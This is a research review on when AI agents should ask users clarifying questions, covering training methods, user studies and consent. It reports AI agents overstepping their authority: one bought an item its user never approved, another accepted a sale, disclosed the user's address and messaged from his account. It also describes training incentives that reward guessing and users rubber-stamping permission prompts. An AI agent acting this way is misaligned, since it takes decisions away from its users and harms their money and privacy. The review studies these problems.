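Tao and colleagues also found that when models reached an ambiguity, those that searched and then asked the user got past it 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed immediately and 51.9% for those that kept searching before they guessed. The models chose when to search, so they may have searched longest where the ambiguity was worst, and the simulated user always had a clue ready. Even so, more searching is a poor substitute for asking when only the user knows the missing fact. The models were often better at catching a false statement in the request than a description that fitted several things equally well. The same pattern appeared with the steak and the party size, since a false statement tends to produce a contradiction that the model can't overlook.

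### How often Claude Code asks its users

Tests can't measure how agents behave with real users, and companies publish little about it. The best figures are for programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers half a million sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

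Anthropic's opening summary instead compares Claude's questions with its users' interruptions on the most complex tasks, so both findings can be true. A blog post by the software company Cosmic reports that on those tasks Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, that it may ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which it proposes a plan before starting work, may affect how often it asks. Complex tasks also contain more to ask about, so Claude could ask twice as often on them than on simple ones and still miss a larger share of the questions it should have asked.

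The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the most common reason agents stopped, at 35%, was to let the user choose between several approaches. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists a further 21% for gathering diagnostic information and 13% for clarifying a vague request. Many of these stops are therefore not about unstated preferences. For example, an agent that needs an error message from the user's screen could not infer it from the user's preferences.

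People sometimes interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections. In some of those cases, Claude probably should have asked. A programmer watching the screen can step in within seconds, but someone whose agent is booking a restaurant while they sleep can't.

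## Can models be trained to ask at the right time?

Agents may guess so readily partly because their training rewarded it. Companies commonly refine language models by having people compare replies to the same message, then training the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that models guess because these raters see only the next reply. A rater may prefer "I've booked the 06:10" to a question because the task looks finished, without seeing the better booking that the question would have led to. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, add that raters may find even a wrong answer more helpful than a question.

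Automatic scoring can have the same effect. Suppose a test scores only the model's first reply, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is 80% sure of its answer scores 0.8 on average by guessing and 0 by asking. Guessing scores higher even if the model is only 10% sure. If the test let the user reply, scored the final answer and deducted 0.05 for the question, a model that asked and then answered correctly would score 0.95.

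Training incentives can also make a model abstain too often. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to abstain from answering unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model did so far more often, and its accuracy on those questions dropped sharply.

### Judging a question by what follows

Early remedies let the conversation continue before scoring it. In STaR-GATE (2024), Andukuri and colleagues had a model practise on simulated users, then trained it on the conversations that made an ideal final reply most likely.

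Zhang and colleagues simulated several users who meant different things by the same request. Each user answers the model's question, and the question is scored by the share of users who then get the answer they wanted. A direct answer can satisfy only the users whose meaning it matches. The method prefers the direct answer when the scores tie, so a needless question loses. This improved the answers of three small models by 4% to 5%, and their decisions about whether to ask by 3%, compared with rating single replies. CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) also simulated later turns of the conversation, and rewarded task results, efficiency and engagement.

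Li, Wu and Meng (2026) object in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that STaR-GATE scores only how a conversation ends, so when it ends well, a useless question gets as much credit as one that helped.

### CIGAsk

The CIGAsk method scores each clarifying question separately. Its main test uses questions about company accounts, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model can ask up to three clarifying questions before it answers. GPT-4o plays a user who knows which year they meant but not the amount.

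The model gets a score for how closely its final answer matches the right one. CIGAsk then adds a reward for each question, called counterfactual information gain:

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(right answer | same conversation without it)

CIGAsk calculates the probabilities with a copy of the model that doesn't change during training. If the reply "2019" raises the probability of the right amount from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3 to get a reward of 0.42. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user only repeats the request, the gain is close to zero. The formula requires the right answer, so it works only in training, unlike the information gain that elicitation methods use to choose questions.

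This reward can't teach anything to a model that never asks. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus or penalty at the end of each conversation:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Based on these figures alone, if a model estimates the chance of ambiguity at p, its expected bonus is 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for not asking, so it should ask when p is above one third. Replacing 0.3 with another positive number wouldn't change that threshold. Like any fixed threshold, the one this bonus sets doesn't account for the stakes.

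The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model. Answer scores run from 0 to 1, and the last four rows are for versions of the method with parts removed or changed.

| | Answer score | Score after asking | Asked if ambiguous | Asked if clear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Told to answer directly | 0.312 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Told to always ask first | 0.177 | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Told to choose | 0.481 | 0.418 | 33% | 41% |
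| Trained on example conversations | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the information reward | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without freezing the scorer | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23% | 10% |

Without the bonus, the model rarely asked. Its questions also failed about twice as often, usually because the model answered them itself or only restated the request. Without the information reward, it still asked often but gained less from asking. In a smaller version with 3 billion parameters, removing the information reward reduced the score after asking almost to zero.

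CIGAsk still asks many needless questions. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. At that rate, 1,000 requests would produce about 140 questions about ambiguous requests and 218 about clear ones, so roughly six in ten questions would be unnecessary. With the same training, Gemma-2-9B asked far fewer needless questions. It asked questions about 3% of clear requests and 81% of ambiguous ones.

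Puzzlingly, answer scores were lower with a bonus of 0.1 (0.702) or 0.5 (0.703) than with no bonus. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance.

Li, Wu and Meng also tested the trained model on two sets of general-knowledge questions it hadn't seen. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in one set and 9.4% in the other, NQ-Open. They take these low rates as a sign of restraint. But Zhang and colleagues note that human annotators found about 56% of NQ-Open's questions ambiguous, so by that measure the model asked far too rarely.

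### Asking in the middle of a task

A personal agent often discovers that it lacks information only after it has started, for example when a search for an order finds nothing. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, trained a separate small model to handle this. Each time the agent uses a tool, the model reads the result and either writes a question for the user or does nothing. Its reward is the rise in the average log-probability of the words that describe the user's true goal. Doing nothing earns zero, so a question that only adds clutter scores lower than not asking.

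The simulated user in training revealed details only when the model asked a specific question. Otherwise, the model could have earned rewards by asking vague questions.

The model trained on customer service tasks for a shop, and Deng and colleagues then tested it on 115 more shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. They report that the average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, although their figures for the individual agents average 27.0% rather than 27.3%. The model asked about 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model several times its size asked 2.6, and success was slightly lower than with no questions.

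Success rose by 5.4 points on the airline tasks and 1.4 on the shop tasks, so the skill seems to transfer. But the airline gain amounts to fewer than three tasks per agent. For the agent used in most of the tests, asking raised success from 15.4% to 17.8%. Giving that agent the full request at the start raised it only to 18%, so most of its failures had little to do with missing information.

Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good. Success on the airline tasks was then 8%, compared with 14.3% when the agent asked no questions, so a well-written question isn't necessarily useful. Their own reward is based on information gain and has the usual limits of that measure. It also doesn't penalize questions for taking up the user's time.

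### Counting the user's effort

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) penalized an agent's questions according to how hard they were to answer. They rewrote detailed software and research requests as vague ones and gave the originals to a simulated user. A question takes low effort if the original request answers it, medium effort if the user has to think and still can't answer, and high effort if the user would have to do some work, such as reading code. The agent earns a reward for completing the task, plus 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort. It loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one.

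A further reward depends on how the user likes to be asked. Sun and colleagues wrote 20 such preferences, including no questions at all and questions only at the start, and kept eight of them out of training. These are the results for finding the code that needs changing, with vague requests:

| | Task score | Low-effort sessions | Preference followed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6% | 13.0% |
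| Their model before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Trained for the task only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Trained without the effort reward | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Trained without the preference reward | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| Trained with all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

The agent trained only for the task learned to find the code but got worse at respecting preferences. Without the effort reward, the agent increasingly asked questions that the user couldn't easily answer. The comparison with GPT-5 is a little unfair, since only the trained models had practised under these scoring rules.

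The fully trained agent asked at least one question on every vague software request and seldom asked any on precise ones. When it also had to repair the code, which it hadn't been trained to do, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on vague requests but fell from 55.8% to about 53% on precise ones.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) also trains a model for software tasks, rewarding it for asking questions that users can answer and that are about the details most likely to affect the result.

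### When the user will answer only a few questions

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use a small number of questions effectively. They took long descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and turned the rest into a short request for an image. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the model's final description.

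Training raised the share of hidden details the model recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% with one question per detail. With no questions, the share stayed at about 14%, so training had improved the model's questions but not its guesses.

The trained models had not learned when to stop asking, because the number of questions in training was fixed. When they could decide when to stop, they stopped too early, and the share of details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Training on simulated impatient users, who might quit at any point, didn't help with such users. The model trained that way recovered 65.9% of the details, while the one trained on patient users recovered 69.1%.

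### Training or calculating?

The alternative to training is to calculate the value of each question when it comes up, as Dong and colleagues do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their version of this calculation with trained models on simulated cooking tasks. A model using the calculation satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences when it was shown examples of other users' preferences, and about 50% without them. A model fine-tuned for the same tasks satisfied 44% and asked five times as many questions. STaR-GATE also did worse than the calculation. The trained models had no incentive to ask fewer questions, so the difference in the number of questions is weaker evidence for the calculation than it seems.

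| | What it needs in advance | Tried on new tasks | Tried with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | Right answers, and labels for ambiguous requests | General-knowledge questions | No |
| Deng and colleagues | Users' true goals | Airline tasks, after training on a shop | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Detailed requests, checkable results, a rule for each preference | Full software repairs | 33 programmers |
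| Pranav M R and colleagues | Detailed descriptions | No | 76 people |
| Calculation by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Nothing, though example users help | Factual questions and cooking, without retraining | No |

The first column is a serious obstacle to training a personal agent. Nobody has a list of what thousands of travellers really wanted from their flights, let alone labels for which of their requests were ambiguous. The calculation doesn't need this data, but it has to simulate users and their replies before every decision, which takes extra computing. It also relies on the model's own estimates of what users want.

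Training may teach an agent a fixed habit of asking instead of a calculation that can adjust when the penalty for a question changes. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) trained an agent to read data files whose format it didn't know. It could check the format first or just try some code, and its instructions gave the penalty for each. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it always checked first, whatever the penalty. When it also received estimated probabilities for the possible formats, its choices varied with the penalties, and its average reward rose slightly, from 0.259 to 0.268. The agent was checking files rather than asking people questions, but the result suggests that it would be sensible to use training to supply the probabilities and have the agent reason from them. Training on the penalties themselves may also work. Ding and colleagues mention a 2025 method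 by Berant and colleagues that adjusts how often a model asks according to a stated penalty.

Both approaches depend on a simulated user. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced GPT-4o in that role with a small model that often misreported what the user meant, CIGAsk's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. Sun and colleagues' agent was less affected when other language models played the user.

*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) imitated users who are hard to understand by blanking out 40% of the sentences in a simulated user's replies. An agent trained on complete replies scored 12.7 points lower on shop tasks with these gaps. Training on the incomplete replies didn't reliably help, and neither did a prompt that made the agent ask five times as often after a missing sentence.

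Training worked better when the agent wrote down, before every action, what the task needed, what was missing and how it was filling the gap. The training method could then compare what the agent did in similar situations across conversations. On booking tasks with damaged replies, this raised a small model's success rate to 76.8%, from 72.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. *MIMESIS* (2026) instead tries to improve the simulated users by training them on real conversations and on people's accounts of why they wrote each message.

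### What happened with real people

In Pranav M R and colleagues' study, 76 people tried to recreate a photograph by describing it to an assistant, which kept asking questions until they told it to stop. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and got images closer to the original. However, the questions and answers were longer, so each conversation was 267 words long instead of 195. The participants could also check their answers against the photograph throughout, while someone planning a holiday has nothing like that to refer to.

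Sun and colleagues had 33 programmers work with three agents on 100 software problems each. The trained agent's overall rating averaged 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. It solved 71% of the problems, compared with 70% before training and 85% for GPT-5, so the programmers probably liked it better than the original model because of how it interacted with them. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and in 79% of cases the programmers thought the number of questions was about right. Some still complained that it asked generic or excessive questions, or got stuck in a loop when they didn't have the details it asked for. It also asked more high-effort questions than the other two agents, although training penalized those most heavily. Sun and colleagues partly attribute this to the simulated user, whose estimates of effort didn't match what real people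 found hard.

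## How does being asked affect the user?

Answering an agent's question can change what the user does next, which the calculations so far leave out. They deduct a few points for each question and include only the answer's effect on what the agent does. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that people who had answered an assistant's questions felt better understood, spent less time checking its recommendations and let more mistakes through.

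### Two questions and a planted mistake

Each of the 180 participants worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as planning an overnight trip to New York or buying a car. Each decision had three parts, and for each part a written brief set a hard constraint and left a preference open. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

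Half the participants got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each question offered two options and gave an advantage and a drawback of each. The assistant based their recommendation on their answers. For any preference it hadn't asked about, the assistant picked an option at random.

Each participant saw three recommendations, one that met every constraint and two that each broke one. In the group with questions, one of the broken constraints came from a part of the brief that a question had covered, and the other came from the part that neither question had covered. For example, the assistant might choose a lock that the user could install without help, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive. The brief stayed on the screen, so participants could find every broken constraint by comparing the recommendations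 with it.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Time spent evaluating it | 81.0 s | 60.4 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations where participants named the fault | 38% | 30% |
| Felt that the assistant understood them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
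| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The difference in how often participants named the fault could be due to chance. The other differences in the table are statistically significant.

Participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of the recommendations with a fault in a part the questions had touched, and named the fault in 23% of them. When the fault was elsewhere, they accepted 43% and named the fault in 37%. The group without questions accepted 39%, so most of the extra acceptance came from faults in the parts the assistant had asked about.

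The questions raised acceptance of correct and faulty recommendations by about the same amount, so participants could apparently still tell good plans from bad ones. The higher acceptance was a benefit when the plans were correct. Participants asked for a different option as a matter of taste on 11% of recommendations, down from 19%, and spent 46 seconds less on each recommendation, which probably saved more time than the two multiple-choice questions had taken.

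### Why did people check less?

Zheng and colleagues base their explanation on grounding, psychologists' term for how people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on. A question, an answer and a sign that the answer registered usually settle a matter. The experiment's questions settled only a preference, but participants may have treated that whole part of the decision as settled. Someone who has said they will install the lock themselves, and sees that in the plan, has little reason to look at the installation again, so they overlook the delivery date.

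Some of the ratings fit this explanation. Participants who had answered questions felt they had fewer requirements to keep track of, but they trusted the assistant no more than the others did. They seem to have concluded that the assistant was taking care of this task, but not that it was reliable in general.

The better fit of the recommendations could also explain the result. Paragraphs about the untouched part were based on a random option, so many participants probably disliked them, read them more closely and found the fault. Familiarity with the options might explain why participants read faster, but it is a weaker explanation for why they accepted more faults.

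The experiment can't separate the effect of grounding from the effect of fit, and the difference matters when choosing between asking and inferring. If a good fit lowers people's guard, an agent that correctly infers its user's preferences will have the same effect without asking anything. A third group, whose preferences the assistant already had, would help settle this.

It is hard to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller in real life. Nobody in the study had to live with the lock or the car, and the constraints came from a brief, whereas people probably remember their own deadlines better than invented ones. On the other hand, the recommendations were only about 200 words long, and broken constraints are among the easier mistakes to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken constraint and one found a factual error. The questions were also rated useful, averaging 7.7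 and 8.0 out of 10, so the results may not apply to poor questions.

### Which questions tire people?

Many tests of agents count questions as if each demanded the same effort from the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tried a more detailed measure, in which a language model scored each question on how easy it was to read and whether it was worth asking. To score well on the second point, a question had to ask for information that the task required, that the user could supply, and that the agent couldn't find in the conversation or look up. Each question then counted as between one and three units of effort.

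Two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher burden score more tiring 75% of the time. Scores for whether the questions were worth asking predicted their choices almost as well on their own (73.6%), while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance (56.7%). People seem to mind a pointless question more than a long one, but this evidence comes from only two people reading conversations with simulated users.

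Timing also matters. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of phone notifications in which people felt most disrupted in the middle of a task and at work. In another study, an agent checked in with people twice a day, and about a third of the conversations ended with the agent's last message unanswered. An unanswered message interrupts the user without settling anything.

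### Approving without reading

Most of the evidence on repeated requests comes from permission prompts in programming. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users approve carelessly. In a separate experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful.

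Programmers report the same habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the problems. Some of those users had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session.

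*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of it in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. But the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

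Fatigue can't explain everything, though. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on every action. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. The second group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the first group. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that things were under control, as answering questions may have done in the smart lock experiment. They may also have wanted some of the extras, such as $12 travel insurance.

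People may be less likely to answer a clarifying question without thinking than a permission prompt, because "Window or aisle?" can't be answered with a reflexive yes. A yes-or-no question such as "Shall I book the 06:10?" still can be. People also seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to decide, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes.

The question about the Lisbon flight was worth 16 points, but only if the user reads it. If the user reads half of such questions and says yes to the rest, it is worth 8. Asking subtracts 5 points, so the agent shouldn't ask once the user reads fewer than about 31% of them. Asking often can make later questions less valuable as well as more annoying, because the user may read fewer of them.

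### Why one fixed cost isn't enough

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* replaces the single cost of a question with separate charges for the interruption, the time the user spends answering and the delay to the task. If the agent withdraws a question before the user gets to it, the user loses no time answering, but the interruption still counts. The results from Zheng and colleagues suggest adding a fourth term:

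cost of asking = interruption + answering time + delay + (chance of another fault × fall in the chance that the user catches it × harm from the fault)

Suppose another fault would lose the user 80 points, and asking makes them 13 percentage points more likely to accept a faulty plan, as it did in the experiment. If one booking in ten contains such a fault, the fourth term is 0.1 × 0.13 × 80, or about 1 point, which is small next to the 5 points we have been using. But Claude Sonnet 5 still failed 46% of the tasks on Avery's phone after the extra step that made it ask more questions. At that rate, the fourth term is 4.8 points, and adding it to the 5 points nearly doubles the total.

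The 13 points are only a rough guide, because some participants who rejected a faulty plan did so for other reasons. Even so, an unreliable agent can't make up for its mistakes just by asking more questions, because the questions may make its user less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

A fixed estimate of how much a question burdens the user can be a reasonable starting point for a new user. It becomes misleading when the agent applies the same estimate to a question during a meeting and one during a quiet evening, or to the first question of the day and the fiftieth.

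### Can an agent learn how its user wants to be asked?

The burden of being asked also varies between people. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22% of respondents refused blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time, while about as many approved by default. The same person may want different treatment in different settings, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

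Li and colleagues built a benchmark, MemPABench, to test whether an agent's memory can capture such wishes. Language models play four users, each with 99 sessions over four simulated months. The users have wishes about 14 aspects of the agent's behaviour, including how much it may do alone, whether it may contact them unprompted, and whether it should infer missing details, ask for all of them in one message, or ask for them one at a time.

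The users don't tell the agent which setting they want, but they react to what it does, for example by objecting to a reminder. Some preferences differ between work and private life, and each user changes five preferences along the way. The users' personalities come from characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, with names and places changed so that the agents couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the shows.

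The table shows how often the agents chose the right setting, averaged over four language models. The second column covers preferences that differ between work and private life, where the agent had to get both right. The third covers preferences that changed, where the agent had to be right both before and after the change.

| | All wishes | Work and private life | Before and after a change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
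| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search through stored messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Notes in a file, read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Told the wish directly | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Choosing at random would have been right 45.2% of the time, so three of the four memory systems were almost useless. They search for passages related to the current request, so they mostly retrieve earlier tasks and events. In the cases Li and colleagues inspected, these three systems gave the agent a relevant wish only 7 times out of 334, compared with 60 out of 111 for the file. In one case, all the systems had stored a user's objection to an unprompted reminder, but only the file showed it to the agent. However, agents using the file often applied a wish from work to private life, or the reverse.

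Even agents that had the right instructions didn't always follow them. When the user wanted questions, whether all at once or one at a time, the agents tended to ask too few and act on assumptions. The benchmark doesn't measure how widely real people's wishes vary, because its four users are based on fictional characters.

### What this means for an agent's questions

The gap between 59% and 99% suggests that an agent should let its user state how they want to be asked, separately for work and private life, instead of inferring this from their reactions. None of these studies tested this with real users over time, and it might work less well than the table suggests. Of the 35 people who set rules in Yan's study, 31 chose "ask" for at least three of the four kinds of action, but as a group the 35 then approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

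The evidence for limiting the number of questions is stronger, though it comes only from simulated users. In the customer service tests by Zhang and colleagues, a limit of three questions reduced the burden on users by 36% and kept 94% of the average task score. Agents that asked nothing already scored fairly well, so the limit kept a smaller share, 80%, of the gain from asking. Checking each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by a further 13% on average, with little effect on the score. The same check without the record made the agents' questions worse.

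An agent can also ask only about decisions that matter. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Li et al., 2025) reports that people whose agent spoke for them in a group chat trusted it more when it sought approval only for sensitive messages than when it sought approval for every message.

Grouping questions into one message should reduce interruptions, but these studies didn't test whether users of personal agents prefer it. Three questions in one message can be harder to answer, and people in an older study enjoyed a chat survey with one question per message more than a longer web form. The better choice may depend on whether the user is around to reply.

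Offering a few options with their drawbacks also looks promising. Only 17% of participants who answered such questions in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues found them an effort. But the experiment didn't compare these questions with open ones, and a list of options can leave out what the user wants.

Zheng and colleagues also suggest showing users what an exchange has and hasn't settled. An agent might write, "I chose a lock you can install yourself. I haven't confirmed that it will arrive this week." They haven't tested such messages and warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could make people check it even less. Another untested idea is to ask users to compare the finished plan with their requirements. That adds an interruption, and users may learn to click through it as they do with permission prompts.

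Their remaining proposal, also untested, is for the agent to recheck the parts of the plan it asked about against the user's requirements before presenting the plan. The agent can do this because it has a record of what it asked. The user doesn't have to read or answer anything extra, and the recheck covers the parts where people in the experiment were most likely to miss a mistake.

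## When should an agent ask even if its guess is probably right?

An agent can recheck its plan against everything the user has told it and still lack the user's agreement. Most of us would object if a friend sold our bicycle while we were away, even if the price was good and the friend was right that we wanted to sell it, because we never agreed to the sale. So far, this report has treated a question as a way to get information, worth asking only if the answer might change what the agent does. That reasoning leaves out the need for agreement, since it implies that an agent certain of its user's answer would never have to ask.

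A prediction is evidence of what someone would decide, while giving permission is something the person does that makes an otherwise unacceptable act acceptable. In the autumn of 2026, two personal agents went ahead in cases where their users expected to make the final decision.

### The swimsuit and the keyboard

Annica Benning, whose agent booked the unwanted table in New York, also ended up with a bikini she hadn't agreed to buy. She had returned a swimsuit and asked Instinct's agent to show her alternatives from the same site. It picked one and sent her a link to approve it. Benning told the Wall Street Journal, in the story that Mint carried, that she never approved it. She got an email confirming the purchase anyway and couldn't cancel the order. She said this happened because Instinct asks for approval whenever it uses a credit card, and this order used store credit.

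Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, the buyer was outside his house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had agreed to the sale, given the buyer his address, and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer arrived, the Los Angeles Times reports. Robb had chosen "always allow" when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address, but he had assumed it would still check with him before accepting an offer or telling anyone where he lived.

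Neither case was mainly a failure to guess what the user liked. Benning might have loved the bikini, and Robb did want to sell the keyboard, which a buyer would need an address to collect.

### Why a good guess may not be enough

People who think an agent needs permission for some choices usually mean choices that involve spending money, can't be undone, reveal private data, or affect other people. They can give several reasons why a guess that is probably right isn't enough.

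One reason to ask anyway is that the money and the secrets belong to the user, and so does the decision about what to do with them. Asking also makes it clear who is responsible for a mistake. If Benning approves a bikini and then dislikes it, the mistake is hers, but if she never approved it, the mistake is someone else's and she shouldn't have to pay for the return. Finally, a company that earned a commission on purchases would have a reason to build an agent that too readily predicts its users would approve them.

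The user also can't correct a wrong guess after an irreversible act or a disclosure. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Los Angeles Times that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen. Similarly, a user can't take back an address once a buyer has seen it.

When an agent's actions affect other people, getting the user's permission may not be enough. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech points out in the same article that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who never agreed to it.

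### Is permission just another cost?

Someone who prefers to weigh costs and benefits can accept most of this and still put it into the calculation. Let p be the probability that the user would say yes, L the loss if the agent acts and the user would have said no, and c the cost of asking. Then add D, the loss to the user from not having been asked, which they suffer even if the agent guessed right. If the user would answer reliably and the action can wait, the agent should ask when

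(1 − p) × L + D > c

Suppose the agent is 99% sure, a wrong guess loses 80 points and asking a question loses 5. The expected loss from a wrong guess is only 0.8 points, so the agent should go ahead if D, the loss from bypassing the person, is zero. If D is 10, the agent should ask, even if it becomes 100% sure. On this account, permission matters because people dislike being bypassed, and the agent needs no special rule about permission.

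The difficulty is where D comes from. If the agent estimates it, an agent that expects its user not to mind will set D near zero and go ahead without asking. A prediction has again replaced permission, this time a prediction of how much being asked matters to the user. Those who insist on permission would say that only the user can decide that.

Nearly every errand, though, spends money, reveals something or affects somebody, even paying two euros for parking or giving a dentist's receptionist a phone number. An agent that asked for approval each time would be tiresome, and its users would soon approve requests without reading them. Some actions therefore have to fall below a threshold for asking, and it is hard to set that threshold without weighing how much each action matters.

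Our two cases suggest opposite answers. Suppose Instinct's agent was 90% sure that Benning wanted the bikini, and that an unwanted one would lose her 40 points, since she could only spend the credit in that shop and might be able to return the bikini. The expected loss from buying is 4 points, less than she would lose by being asked, so without D the agent should buy. That seems wrong, because the agent had already requested her approval and she hadn't answered. A careful calculation would include her silence as evidence and give D some weight, but the simple rule that no answer means no purchase leads to the same decision without any estimates.

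Weighing works better with the keyboard. If a stranger turning up unannounced at night loses Robb 500 points, even a 2% chance that he would object is an expected loss of 10 points, so Muse should have asked. A rule that only checked whether permission existed would have let Muse continue, because Robb had tapped "always allow". He probably hadn't understood what he was allowing, but to take that into account, somebody has to work out what he thought he was agreeing to, which is another inference about an unstated wish.

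### How the law fills gaps in instructions

Courts have long had to make such inferences about human agents, such as brokers and employees. In the United States, they often turn to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law. Under section 2.02, an agent has authority to do what the principal (the person the agent acts for) designates or implies, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act.

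"Reasonably" is also defined. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context. An assistant told to "get me to Lisbon by Thursday" can therefore buy a ticket, choose a seat and pay for a suitcase without asking about each.

This still lets the agent infer a lot, but only from what the principal has communicated, in words or by conduct. Correctly guessing a wish that the principal has never expressed doesn't give the agent authority to act on it. The official comments add that serious consequences for the principal can be a reason to doubt that a loose instruction covers an act.

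The law also lets a principal ratify something afterwards that the agent did without authority, and it then counts as authorised. Ratification would be unnecessary if an act were already authorised whenever the principal would have agreed to it.

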